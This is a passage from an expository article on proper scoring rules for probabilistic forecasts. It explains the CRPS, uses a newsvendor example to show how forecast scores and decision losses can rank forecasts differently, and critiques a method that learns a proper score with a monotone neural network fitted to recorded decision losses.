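# Learning a forecast scoring rule from decision outcomes with a neural network

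## Forecast scores, decision losses and why they rank forecasts differently

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to every value that an unknown quantity might take, such as next month's sales or the number of patients a hospital will admit. There are two common ways to judge a forecast afterwards. A statistician compares the forecast distribution with the outcome and computes an accuracy score, which measures what is usually called forecast "quality". The person who used the forecast can instead measure the loss from the decision it led to, which reflects forecast "value". The two results can disagree. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, note that researchers in finance, supply chain management and meteorology have repeatedly found this over the past few decades.

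In *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025) propose learning a score to close the gap between forecast scores and decision losses. They train a neural network to reshape a standard accuracy score until the reshaped score reproduces the actual results of decisions. They knew of no earlier work that had done this with scoring rules, so the direct literature is small, but the underlying theory is much older and well settled.

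### Scoring rules and honest forecasts

A scoring rule is a function S(F, y) that assigns a numerical penalty to a forecast distribution F once the outcome y is known, so lower scores are better. Evaluators average scores over many forecasts because even a good forecast can score badly when an unlikely outcome occurs.

Some functions of this type reward a forecaster for stating a probability she doesn't believe. Suppose she believes that rain has a 70% chance, and her penalty is the absolute gap between the probability she states and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). She expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if she states 70%, but only 0.30 if she states 100%. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) list this penalty as improper in *Properization*. Squaring the gap gives the Brier score, which removes the incentive to exaggerate. Her expected penalty is then 0.21 if she states 70%, the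 lowest she can achieve, and 0.30 if she states 100%.

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. In symbols, when the outcome Y follows the distribution G,

E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y) for every forecast F.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G, so that no other forecast does as well as the truth. If the rule is only proper, another forecast can tie with the truth.

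For quantities on a number line the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Write F(z) for the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z. With perfect foresight this function would have been a step, 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. The CRPS is the squared gap between the forecast's curve and that step, added up over all values:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

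where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. At each z the integrand is a Brier score for the yes-or-no question of whether the outcome will be at most z, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes the CRPS in this way, as an integral of Brier scores. Strict propriety follows quickly. If G is the true distribution, the expected integrand at z is

G(z)(1 − G(z)) + (F(z) − G(z))².

The forecaster has no influence on the first term. The second vanishes at every z only if F = G. (This needs distributions with a finite mean, since otherwise the integrals can be infinite.)

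Many forecasting models produce random samples and no formula for F. For these there is an equivalent form, CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from F. With M samples x₁, …, x_M it becomes

(1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|.

The first term is the average distance from the samples to the outcome, and the second subtracts an amount that grows with the spread of the samples. For samples of 40, 50 and 90 and an outcome of 60, the average distance is 20, the second term is 11.1, and the CRPS is 8.9. (The formula in the main text of Shahroudi and colleagues' paper is missing the first 1/M; the one in their appendix is correct.) A forecast of a single value has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error. The CRPS is in the same units as the outcome, which makes it easy to interpret.

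### A seller who must order before demand arrives

A seller buys stock at 10 per unit and sells it at 25. Each unsold unit costs another 2 to hold and is worth nothing afterwards. She must choose her order a before she learns the demand d. Her profit is

25 × min(a, d) − 10a − 2 × max(a − d, 0).

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. Shahroudi and colleagues use the same formula, with prices that change over time, for a seafood distributor who orders tuna every month. The round numbers here are only for illustration.

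The decision loss is the cost that her decision incurs once demand is in, here the profit with its sign reversed. Regret is the decision loss minus the loss of the best decision in hindsight. In hindsight the seller would have ordered exactly d and earned 15d. If she ordered too little, she earned 15a, and she regrets the margin of 15 on every unit she could have sold and did not have. If she ordered too much, every surplus unit cost her 10 to buy and 2 to hold. So

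regret = 15 × (units short) + 12 × (units over).

The best response to a forecast F, often called the Bayes act, is the decision with the lowest expected loss if F is true. Suppose she plans to order a units and considers one more. The extra unit saves 15 if demand exceeds a, which has probability 1 − F(a), and costs 12 if it does not, which has probability F(a). Adding units lowers her expected loss until 15(1 − F(a)) = 12F(a), that is, until F(a) = 15/27 ≈ 0.556. Her best order is therefore the 0.556 quantile of the forecast, the value that demand stays below with probability 0.556.

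Gerding and colleagues show that with a cost C for each unit purchased and a loss L for each unit of unmet need, the right quantile level is 1 − C/L. The seller's regret fits this pattern because it equals 12a + 27 × max(d − a, 0) − 12d, and her order doesn't affect the last term. Her C is therefore 12 and her L is 27. She needs only that quantile of the forecast distribution, and the rest of the distribution's shape doesn't affect her order.

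### Why the loss of a best response is a proper scoring rule

Take any decision problem with a loss L(a, y). Give the decision-maker a forecast F, let her choose her best response a_F, wait for the outcome, and write down the loss. The result,

S(F, y) = L(a_F, y),

depends on the forecast and the outcome and on nothing else, so it is a scoring rule. It is also proper. Suppose the true distribution is G. A decision-maker with the forecast G chooses a_G, which by definition has the lowest expected loss under G of all the decisions open to her. The decision a_F is one of those. So the expected loss of a_G is no higher than that of a_F, and this is the inequality that propriety requires.

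Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, give this proof in one line and say that it covers virtually any decision problem; if several decisions tie for best, any of them will do. Grünwald and Dawid made the point earlier in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*. The result also holds for regret, which is the loss minus an amount that depends only on the outcome. Since that amount is the same for every forecast, subtracting it doesn't change their order.

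The word "virtually" allows for cases in which no best decision exists. Brehmer and Gneiting give an example in which the decision is to state a mean and a variance, and the loss is the squared error of the stated mean divided by the stated variance. A larger stated variance always gives a lower expected loss, so there is no best decision and the construction cannot be applied.

A score built from decision losses can fail to be strictly proper, because two forecasts that lead to the same decision have the same loss whatever happens. In an example from Gerding and colleagues, an official divides a fixed supply between two places. The average needs are 1 and 4 in one forecast, and 2 and 8 in the other. For the exponential distributions in the example, the best division splits the supply in the ratio of the average needs, so both forecasts lead to the same split and earn the same score, although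 the needs are twice as large in the second. Shahroudi and colleagues write that the score is "(strictly) proper" when every forecast has a unique best response, but that condition is not enough for strict propriety. Under squared error, the unique best response is the mean of the forecast, so all forecasts with the same mean tie.

Conversely, every proper scoring rule S is the loss of a best response in some decision problem. In that problem, the decision is which distribution to announce, and the loss is S itself. Because S is proper, announcing F is a best response for someone who believes F, and the loss is then S(F, y). Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove both directions for finitely many possible outcomes, and *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) proves the converse for general outcomes.

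Even if the converse is trivial, it has a practical consequence, which Raeth and Ludwig (2025) spell out for the CRPS in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*. Anyone who evaluates forecasts with the CRPS implicitly accepts some structure of costs as appropriate, usually without examining it. Accuracy scores are also decision losses, but they may correspond to a different decision from the one the forecast user faces.

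### A reversal in the seller's case

Suppose that true demand is uniform between 0 and 100, and the seller can choose between two forecasts. Forecast B puts all the probability on a demand of 55.6. Forecast C is uniform between 20 and 120. C describes demand much better than B, because it has the right shape and width, though it is 20 units too high, while B leaves out uncertainty entirely.

The true distribution has an expected CRPS of 16.7, the integral of G(z)(1 − G(z)), which is the lowest possible value. C's expected CRPS is higher by the integral of the squared gap between its distribution function and G. The gap is 0.2 from 20 to 100, which adds 3.2, and the ranges below 20 and above 100 together add about 0.5, for a total of 20.4. B's expected CRPS is 25.3, the average distance between demand and 55.6.

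The best order is the 0.556 quantile of the true distribution, which is 55.6. B puts all its probability on that value, so a seller who follows B also orders 55.6. The 0.556 quantile of C is 75.6, so a seller who follows C orders 20 units too many. Under true demand, an order of a has an expected regret of 0.06a² + 0.075(100 − a)², or equivalently 333.3 + 0.135(a − 55.6)². Ordering 20 units too many therefore raises expected regret by 0.135 × 400 = 54.

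| Forecast | Expected CRPS | Order | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution (uniform, 0 to 100) | 16.7 | 55.6 | 333 |
| B (55.6 with certainty) | 25.3 | 55.6 | 333 |
| C (uniform, 20 to 120) | 20.4 | 75.6 | 387 |

C scores clearly better than B on the CRPS, but the seller who picks it for that reason gives up about 13% of her expected profit, which falls from 417 to 363 a period. More data would not change this, because these scores and profits are already expected values. The table also shows that regret is not strictly proper, since B has the same regret as the true distribution.

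The rankings differ because the CRPS averages over many sellers, while the decision loss is for one. Gerding and colleagues show that averaging over purchase decisions with different costs and losses gives the CRPS. Up to a constant factor, it is the average regret of a population of sellers whose best orders cover every quantile level from 0 to 1. Under B, all of them order 55.6, which is ideal for a seller at level 0.556 but far too low for one at level 0.9, who has large margins and cheap storage and should order 90. Under C, nearly all of them order 20 units too many, a moderate mistake that hardly varies between sellers. B is better for sellers between levels of about 0.36 and 0.76, and C is better for the rest. C has the lower average regret, but the seller with prices 25, 10 and 2 is in the middle of B's range, so B is better for her.

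Rankings also change with real forecasts, not only with contrived ones like B, whose single value sits in a convenient place. Gerding and colleagues took published forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States and evaluated how well each would have divided 15,000 units of a medical resource among the states. They compared the results with the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS from a set of forecast quantiles. For January 3, 2022, near the peak of the Omicron wave, the model with the second-best interval score of ten had the third-worst allocation. Its distributions were often closer to the observed numbers, but its forecasts for the states were wrong relative to one another, so its allocation would have given places such as Pennsylvania and Michigan surplus supplies that Florida and California could have used. The model with the best allocation that week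 ranked only fourth on the interval score, because it predicted too few admissions overall.

The two rankings disagreed less over thirteen weeks. The same four models took the top four places in both, and the same five took the bottom five, though in somewhat different orders. The allocation problem was also hypothetical. The study is therefore good evidence that the two rankings can differ, but weaker evidence of how much the difference matters in practice.

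Raeth and Ludwig found something similar in weather forecasting. They compared a conventional ensemble forecast with a machine-learning model on decisions about frost protection, heat protection and wind power sales. The better model could differ even between similar-looking tasks. They, too, used invented but plausible cost functions.

### Perfect forecasts, imperfect forecasts and the choice of score

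By definition, the true distribution ranks first under every proper score, alone or in a tie, and it would be the best forecast for every decision. The choice of score matters because real forecasts are imperfect, and an imperfect forecast is wrong in some places and right in others. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that different proper scores will unavoidably rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data. Strictly proper scores can also rank forecasts differently. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) compares two imperfect forecasts of a normally distributed quantity using the CRPS and the spherical score, both strictly proper. One forecast does better on the CRPS, but their expected spherical scores are equal.

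Propriety is therefore a minimum requirement. It rules out scores that a forecaster can improve by misreporting, but a very large family of scores is proper. Choosing among them requires knowing what the forecasts are for.

### When a learned score is worth having

*Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) recommends that a decision-maker who knows what bad forecasts cost her use a scoring function that reflects those costs. It also advises choosing the function before looking at the data, because otherwise one can pick the score that produces the ranking one wants. The seller knows her costs, so she can score any forecast with her regret formula once demand is known, and she doesn't need a neural network. In more complicated problems, it may still be possible to derive a score from known costs or to simulate one.

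Two situations are harder. In one, anyone may run the decision process, but it is slow. It might involve a large optimisation problem that takes hours to solve, and comparing twenty forecasting models over several years of data would mean solving it thousands of times. Shahroudi and colleagues give this as a main reason for their method, in which the evaluator runs the decision process on a limited number of cases, fits a score to the results, and then uses that score to evaluate forecasts in almost no time.

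In the other case, people have recorded the costs but have no formula for them. Suppose the seller's accounts show what she lost each month, including the cost of spoiled goods, rushed deliveries and customers who left and did not come back. She knows the totals but not how they depend on the order and the demand. This is probably common. Raeth and Ludwig searched for weather-dependent decisions with explicit cost functions, found none, and suggest that real ones may often be too commercially or politically sensitive to publish. Statisticians have long adapted scores such as the CRPS by hand, putting more weight on the outcomes that matter most. The seller would struggle to choose those weights herself, but a learned score derives them from her records.

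A third option, decision-focused learning, is to leave the score unchanged and train the forecasting model to produce forecasts that lead to good decisions. This suits an organisation that builds its own forecasts for one purpose, but not a weather service, which cannot anticipate every use of its forecasts. It also does not help a buyer choose among forecasts that others have already made.

Learning a score requires the forecast, the outcome and the decision loss for every past case. The forecast and outcome must also determine the loss, at least roughly. Shahroudi and colleagues assume that the decision-maker always chose her best response to the forecast. If the seller instead added a few units whenever she had a good feeling about the month, part of her recorded loss comes from her hunches, and no function of forecast and outcome can reproduce it.

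## Building a trainable score that still rewards honest forecasts

Training an ordinary regression network on past cases does not guarantee a proper scoring rule. The network would take the forecast samples and the outcome as inputs and predict the recorded loss, and with enough data it might fit the losses well. But its expected score may be lowest for a forecast other than the one the forecaster believes, and a forecaster who found this out could improve her score by misreporting.

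A, score stays proper during training if its function is proper for all parameter values. This requirement need not exclude the scores of interest, those that measure decision loss, because the loss from a best response to the forecast is itself a proper score. However, each known construction covers only some of the proper scores.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

An evaluator who cares more about some outcomes than others might multiply each score by a weight for the outcome that occurred, w(y) × S(F, y). *Weighted scoring rules*, the guide to the forecast-evaluation software package scoringrules, explains that the score is then improper, because the best forecast exaggerates the true probability of the heavily weighted outcomes. Suppose that true demand is uniform between 0 and 100 and the seller counts only the months in which demand exceeds 80. A forecaster then gets the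 best expected score by forecasting a uniform distribution between 80 and 100 every month, because months with lower demand don't affect her score.

The threshold-weighted CRPS has the weight inside the integral:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² w(z) dz, with w(z) ≥ 0.

The weight depends on the threshold z but not on the outcome. The true distribution minimizes the expected squared gap at each threshold, and multiplying the gap by a non-negative weight doesn't change that. The score is therefore proper for every non-negative weight, and strictly proper if the weight is positive everywhere.

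The same score has a second form. Let v be a function whose slope is the weight, so that v(x) − v(x′) is the integral of w from x′ to x. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, call v the chaining function and show that

twCRPS(F, y) = E|v(X) − v(y)| − ½ E|v(X) − v(X′)|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from F. This is the ordinary CRPS after v has moved both the forecast and the outcome. A stretch of outcomes with weight 2 becomes twice as long, and a stretch with weight 0 shrinks to a point. An evaluator with forecast samples only has to apply v to each sample and to the outcome, and can then run existing CRPS software.

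The earlier forecast, with samples of 40, 50 and 90 and an outcome of 60, had a CRPS of 8.9. With a weight of 1 above 60 and 0 below, the chaining function is max(z, 60), so the samples become 60, 60 and 90 and the outcome stays at 60. The average distance is now 10 and the spread term is 6.7, so the score is 3.3. The other 5.6 of the original CRPS came from thresholds below 60.

### A score with K adjustable weights

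The simplest trainable version cuts the outcome range into K bins and gives each bin one constant weight. The integral then splits into a sum,

S(F, y) = w₁A₁(F, y) + … + w_K A_K(F, y),

where A_k is the squared gap (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² integrated over bin k alone. The A_k contain no parameters, so the evaluator computes them once for each past case and has only the K weights left to find.

To compute A_k from samples, we clip every sample and the outcome to bin k and then take the ordinary CRPS. Clipping moves values below the bin up to its lower edge and values above the bin down to its upper edge. With bins up to 50, from 50 to 75, and above 75, the example forecast's samples become 50, 50 and 75 when clipped to the middle bin. The forecast has A₁ = 1.1, A₂ = 6.1 and A₃ = 1.7, which add up to the full CRPS of 8.9. Weighting these terms by 1, 3 and 0.5 gives a score of 20.3.

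A bin's term also depends on how much probability the forecast puts on each side of the bin, because samples outside the bin are moved to its nearest edge. Allen and colleagues note that this holds for any weight that covers a bounded interval.

Each A_k is a threshold-weighted CRPS with weight 1 in the bin and 0 elsewhere, and is therefore proper. A sum of proper scores with non-negative weights is also proper, and this one is strictly proper if all K weights are positive. To keep a weight from going negative during fitting, the evaluator can write it as a square, w_k = u_k², and adjust u_k freely. She can also add a constant, or any other amount that depends only on the outcome, because this doesn't change which forecast has the lowest expected score.

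### From bins to a network

With bins, the evaluator has to pick the edges. Shahroudi and colleagues avoid this by letting a neural network learn the chaining function directly. Their network v takes one number and returns one number. For each case, every one of the M forecast samples passes through it, and so does the outcome, M + 1 passes with the same parameters. A fixed scoring rule then compares the transformed samples with the transformed outcome, and an output map h converts the result to the scale of the decision loss:

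learned score = h( (1/M) Σⱼ |v(xⱼ) − v(y)| − (1/(2M²)) Σⱼ Σₖ |v(xⱼ) − v(xₖ)| ).

The middle part has no parameters, but gradients pass through it, so training can adjust v on one side and h on the other. The fixed rule could be another proper score. The paper uses the CRPS because it works directly on samples, whereas the logarithmic score needs a probability density.

The samples and the outcome have to go through the same map. If one map left the samples unchanged and another added 10 to the outcome, a forecaster would score best by announcing a distribution 10 units too high.

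Different parameter settings can give the same score. Adding a constant to v does not change any distance. Doubling v doubles the CRPS, but halving the slope of h cancels this. When the CRPS is used between v and h, the slope of h is therefore redundant, and h contributes only its constant term.

For most of their experiments, Shahroudi and colleagues used the ReLU activation, which returns max(x, 0). A network of ReLU units and linear layers is piecewise linear, so its slope, the weight, is constant between kinks. Such a network is a K-bin score with movable edges. The version they chose has one hidden layer of 50 units in the input map, and each unit contributes one or two kinks, so it has at most about a hundred edges. The K-bin score itself is linear in its weights, so it is much easier to fit than the network.

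### How to make a network monotone

A chaining function with a non-negative slope never decreases. A network has this property if all the coefficients that multiply inputs are non-negative and all its activation functions are non-decreasing. When the input rises, no unit in the first layer falls, because each unit adds up non-negative multiples of the input and passes the sum through a non-decreasing function. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the output. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) presents this proof as a short induction and keeps the coefficients non-negative by squaring them, though taking absolute values also works.

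With ReLU, this construction can produce only convex functions, whose slope never falls, because ReLU is convex and stacking non-decreasing convex functions gives another convex function. This severely limits a chaining function. Its slope is the weight, so a plain ReLU network with non-negative coefficients can learn only weights that rise or stay level as the outcome grows. It could emphasise very high demand, but not demand around the seller's usual order. Bounded activations such as the sigmoid avoid this limit, but they make the whole network bounded, so it cannot continue a trend beyond the data (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025, *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*). As a chaining function, such a network flattens out at both ends, so forecast errors at extreme outcomes add almost nothing to the score. Bounded activations can also slow training badly, because their gradients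 vanish where they level off.

Shahroudi and colleagues use a layer from Runje and Shankaranarayana's *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023). It keeps the sign constraint but divides each layer's units among three activations: a convex one such as ReLU, its concave mirror image −ReLU(−x), and a bounded one made from the two. Convex units can add weight towards high outcomes, concave units towards low outcomes, and bounded units in between. Sartor and colleagues later proved that three hidden layers alternating ReLU with its mirror image can pass through any finite set of points on a non-decreasing curve, which suggests that the bounded units are unnecessary in deeper networks.

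In one of Shahroudi and colleagues' experiments, non-negative coefficients did not guarantee a non-decreasing v. For their most complex chaining function, a sum of sigmoids, they replaced ReLU with GELU, a similar but smooth function that isn't monotone. As its input rises from far below zero to about −0.75, GELU falls from 0 to about −0.17, then rises. The fitted curve was still almost identical to the true one. Propriety does not depend on v being monotone, so a decrease in v would not have made the score improper.

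### What propriety requires of the two maps

Shahroudi and colleagues' Proposition 1 starts from a (strictly) proper score L, applies a continuous map v to forecast and outcome and a continuous map h to the result, and states when the new score is (strictly) proper. According to the proposition, this happens if and only if

1. v is a one-to-one map of the outcome range onto itself, and
2. h(s) = as + b with a > 0.

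The "if" half is correct. When the outcome Y follows G, the transformed outcome v(Y) follows the transformed version of G. Since L is proper, no transformed forecast has a lower expected score than the transformed G, so a forecaster who announces G gets the lowest expected score. Multiplying the score by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which forecast is best.

This argument doesn't require v to be one-to-one. That assumption matters only for strictness, because it ensures that different forecasts have different transformed distributions. For a score that is merely proper, v can be flat in places or even go up and down. Allen and colleagues prove, for a broad class of scores that includes the CRPS, that the transformed score is proper for any chaining function as long as the expectations are finite. They also prove that if the original score is strictly proper, the transformed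 score is strictly proper if and only if v is one-to-one.

The "only if" half of the proposition is therefore too strong. The function max(z, 60) maps every outcome below 60 to the same value, yet its score is proper. A forecast with samples of 40, 50 and 90 and one with samples of 10, 20 and 90 get the same score for every possible outcome, so the score is not strictly proper, but neither forecast can have a better expected score than the true distribution. The proof in the appendix of Shahroudi and colleagues' paper shows only that strict propriety fails. The proposition as worded would rule out two of the four chaining functions in their synthetic experiments, one for a threshold and one for an interval. The function v also does not have to reach every value in the outcome range. A sum of sigmoids is bounded but increases everywhere, so its score is strictly proper.

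A monotone network is still a sensible choice. It lets the evaluator read the slope of v as a weight and check whether it looks plausible. It also keeps v from taking the same value at very low and very high demand, which could happen if the curve rose and then fell. If strict propriety matters, she can add a small multiple of z to v to remove any flat stretches.

The condition on h matters more. It isn't enough for h to be monotone, since taking the square root or the square of a score are both increasing functions, and either can reward a dishonest forecast. For a quantity that is either 0 or 1, the CRPS is the Brier score. Its square root is the improper penalty from the rain example, under which a forecaster who believes in a 70% chance does best to state 100%. If the Brier score is squared instead, her expected penalty for stating a probability p is 0.7(1 − p)⁴ + 0.3p⁴, and she does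 best to state about 57%.

This condition has exceptions, but they don't affect the CRPS of a continuous quantity. For yes-or-no outcomes, the map h(s) = ⅔s^(3/2) − ½s² turns the Brier score into another strictly proper score. If p is the forecast probability and π the true one, the derivative of the expected penalty is 2p(1 − p)(p − π), so the only minimum is at p = π. The proof of Proposition 1 doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the score of a fixed forecast takes every value in some interval as the outcome varies, and with two possible outcomes it takes at most two values. The CRPS of a continuous quantity such as demand meets this assumption, so h must be a straight line.

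Shahroudi and colleagues describe their network's output map inconsistently. In one part of the appendix, they define it as h(x) = wx + b with w > 0, which ensures that the score still rewards honest forecasts. In the list of settings a page later, they give it two layers of ten units, and in the main text they call it a monotone transformation. If the layers are purely linear, they reduce to a single linear function and the two appendix descriptions agree. If they contain ReLU activations, which the settings list as the standard choice, the output map can be nonlinear and the trained score may reward dishonest forecasts. It is unclear from the paper which version produced the results. Using a single positive slope and a constant for h avoids the problem.

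### When the match can be exact

Lemma 2 in the same paper says when a transformation can reproduce a target score perfectly. It concerns scores of the form

∫ w(z) k(F(z), 1{y ≤ z}) dz,

where k is a strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event. With the squared gap as k, this is the threshold-weighted CRPS. Suppose that two such scores share the same k but have different weights, both positive and continuous, and that each weight integrates to 1. Then some increasing map v turns the first score into the second exactly.

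The map v matches cumulative weights. Let W₁(t) and W₂(t) be the total weight below t in the starting score and in the target, and choose v so that W₁(v(t)) = W₂(t). Differentiating both sides gives w₁(v(t)) v′(t) = w₂(t), as the change of variables z = v(t) requires inside the integral. For example, suppose demand lies between 0 and 100, the starting weight is constant, and the target weight is proportional to demand. Then v(t) = t²/100, which moves demand of 50 to 25 and demand of 90 to 81, so differences grow at the top of the range and shrink at the bottom.

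The condition on total weight excludes the ordinary CRPS on the whole real line, although the method starts from that score and Shahroudi and colleagues list it as a special case. The CRPS has weight 1 at every threshold, so its total weight there is infinite. On a bounded range such as 0 to 100, rescaling the weight by a constant fixes this. On the whole line, the lemma's conclusion can fail as stated, because if the target weight has a finite total, a function v whose slope is proportional to that weight is bounded and cannot take every real value.

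The method still works, because Allen and colleagues' formula for the chaining function v turns the CRPS into any threshold-weighted CRPS without a condition on total weight. For example, if the target weight is a normal density, v is the normal distribution function, which stays between 0 and 1, and the match is exact. Neither result helps with a decision loss that is not a threshold-weighted CRPS.

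### Two other ways to guarantee propriety

Weighting thresholds is one of several ways to parameterise proper scores. Another starts from the expected score of an honest forecaster. For a yes-or-no event, let H(p) be her expected penalty when the true probability is p and she states p. When lower scores are better, H is concave, so its graph never lies above any of its tangent lines. Savage showed in 1971 that H determines the whole score. The score for a stated probability p is the height of the tangent to H at p, measured at 1 if the event happened and at 0 if it did not. For the Brier score, H(p) = p(1 − p), and the tangent at p has height (1 − p)² at 1 and p² at 0, which are the Brier penalties for the two outcomes.

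Propriety follows from the picture. If the true probability is g and a forecaster states p, her expected penalty is the height at g of the tangent drawn at p. That is never below H(g), the penalty for honesty. (Shahroudi and colleagues use Savage's formula in their proof but call the curve convex, which is right only when higher scores are better.)

An evaluator can therefore learn any concave curve H, or equivalently the convex function −H, and obtain a proper score from it. ReLU networks with non-negative coefficients tend to be convex, which is a problem for chaining functions but useful here. The first layer can have coefficients of either sign because H need not be monotone.

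Machine-learning researchers have used this theory to learn losses for classifiers. In *All your loss are belong to Bayes*, Walder and Nock (2020) learn a proper loss for two classes through the monotone function that links a classifier's raw output to a probability. LegendreTron (2023) extends the idea to many classes by using the gradient of a learned convex function. Both methods show that a proper loss can be learned. However, they train it together with the classifier on labelled examples, not on decision losses, so they don't show that it would match anyone's costs.

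The other approach builds scores from simple decisions. Suppose someone can take a precaution against an event. She loses c if she takes it and the event doesn't happen, and 1 − c if she doesn't take it and the event happens. Her best response is to take the precaution when the forecast probability exceeds c. Her loss is then a proper score, though a crude one that treats all forecasts on the same side of c alike. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that under mild conditions every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a mixture of these elementary scores, with non-negative weights on the values of c. The Brier score weights all values of c equally. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2016), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, derived similar mixtures for forecasts that consist of a single quantile or expectile (a relative of the mean that treats errors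 in the two directions unequally).

The evaluator can score a whole distribution by applying the elementary scores, for every z, to the event that the outcome is at most z. Each pair (c, z) then has a non-negative weight, and on a grid these weights are as easy to combine as those of the K-bin score.

The seller's regret has this form. Her order can be split into one decision per unit, and she leaves out the z-th unit if the forecast probability of demand up to z exceeds 0.556. Her regrets of 15 per unit short and 12 per unit over equal 27 × 0.556 and 27 × 0.444, so her regret is the mixture with a weight of 27 at c = 0.556 for every z and no weight at any other c. The CRPS spreads its weight evenly over all values of c, and a threshold-weighted CRPS can change the weight only from one z to another, so neither can reproduce her regret. The larger family can, but a grid with ten values of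 c has ten times as many weights to estimate from the same records as a threshold-weighted CRPS.

### What propriety protects, and what it leaves open

The seller's two imperfect forecasts, B (55.6 with certainty) and C (uniform between 20 and 120), show how much the constraint is worth. True demand is again uniform between 0 and 100. Take a score with two bins, one below 80 and one above. The expected scores under three sets of weights are:

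| Weight below 80 | Weight above 80 | True distribution | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16.7 | 25.3 | 20.4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 1 | −5 | 6.3 | 13.3 | 3.6 |

Suppose equal weights are right for some user, but a poor fit produces the second row. B now ranks ahead of C, so the user picks the worse forecast. The true distribution still comes first, as it would with any non-negative weights, so a forecaster who knows it has no reason to announce anything else. In the third row, the fit was unconstrained and one weight came out negative. C now beats the truth by a wide margin because the score rewards errors above 80. Even a small negative weight would let some forecasts beat the truth, for example one that is correct below 80 and badly wrong above it.

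This protection is limited, because an evaluator usually has to choose among imperfect forecasts. A learned score with nearly all its weight in a region that demand rarely reaches is proper, but it barely separates good forecasts from bad ones. The guarantee also applies only to expected scores, so the true distribution can score worse than another forecast in a single month. When demand is 55, for example, the ordinary CRPS is 0.6 for B and 8.6 for the true distribution. An evaluator therefore needs many months of scores before she can expect the true distribution to come out ahead.

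## Fitting the score to recorded decision losses

Any non-negative weights give a proper score, so the evaluator is free to choose the ones that best match her recorded losses. Shahroudi and colleagues treat this as a regression problem. The forecast and the outcome are the inputs, the decision loss is the target, and training minimises the squared gap between the learned score and the loss. The procedure has five steps:

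1. Run a trained forecasting model on cases that it did not see in training, and keep the samples that make up each forecast.
2. Find the best response to each forecast and compute its decision loss once the outcome is known. Each case is now a triple of forecast, outcome and loss.
3. Split the triples into a part for training and a part for monitoring.
4. Adjust the score's parameters to minimise the average squared gap on the training part. The gap on the monitoring part can help to decide when to stop, or how large a network to use.
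5. Apply the fitted score to a separate test set and compare it with the losses there.

The cases have to be new to the forecasting model because a model's forecasts are usually unrealistically accurate on its training data, which would leave few large errors for fitting the score. With monthly data, the evaluator can create new cases by backtesting, which means forecasting each past month from the months before it. If she has records of real decisions, she can skip the second step. The forecasting model stays the same throughout. In *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, Komisarenko (2026) adds that the evaluator can refit the score periodically as new losses come in.

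Because the gap is squared, a month in which the score is off by 2 million euros counts four times as much as one in which it is off by 1 million, so a few months with very large misses can determine much of the fit.

### Linear regression for the K-bin score

For the K-bin score, the fit is a linear regression. The evaluator has already computed the bin terms A₁ᵢ, …, A_Kᵢ for each case i. She looks for the weights and the constant b that minimise

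Σᵢ (b + w₁A₁ᵢ + … + w_K A_Kᵢ − ℓᵢ)², with every w_k ≥ 0,

where ℓᵢ is the recorded loss. Statisticians call this non-negative least squares, and standard software solves it quickly. When an ordinary regression would give some bin a negative weight, the constrained fit usually sets that weight to 0 and readjusts the others. The constant can have either sign. The problem is convex, so the solver cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

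The result of training a network can depend on the random starting values, the learning rate and when training stops. Shahroudi and colleagues chose their settings by hand on synthetic data, trying up to three monotone layers, and then used the same architecture on real data. They do not report repeated runs from different starting values, so it is unclear how much their results would vary.

### Two measures of the match

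The study uses two measures to compare the fitted score with the losses. One is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the learned score and the loss. The other is Kendall's tau, which measures whether two lists put the same cases in the same order. Take every possible pair of cases. A pair is concordant if the case with the higher loss also has the higher learned score, and discordant if it has the lower one. Then

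tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs).

Suppose four months have losses of 5, 8, 20 and 30 and learned scores of 6, 4, 25 and 22. Four of the six pairs are concordant and two are discordant, so tau is 0.33. Tau is 1 when the two orders are the same, −1 when they are reversed, and around 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the share of concordant pairs is (1 + tau)/2.

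The two measures can come apart. Adding 1,000 to every learned score would ruin the absolute error but leave tau unchanged.

### Raw loss or regret as the target

In the main text of their paper, Shahroudi and colleagues define the target as the profit from each decision. Lower scores are better, so the evaluator has to fit the score to minus the profit. With non-negative weights and a positive output slope, the learned score can only rise as a single-value forecast moves away from the outcome, so it is badly suited to a target that, like profit, falls as errors grow.

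Reversing the sign leaves a larger problem. With perfect foresight of the demand d, the seller would have earned 15d, so her raw loss is

raw loss = regret − 15d.

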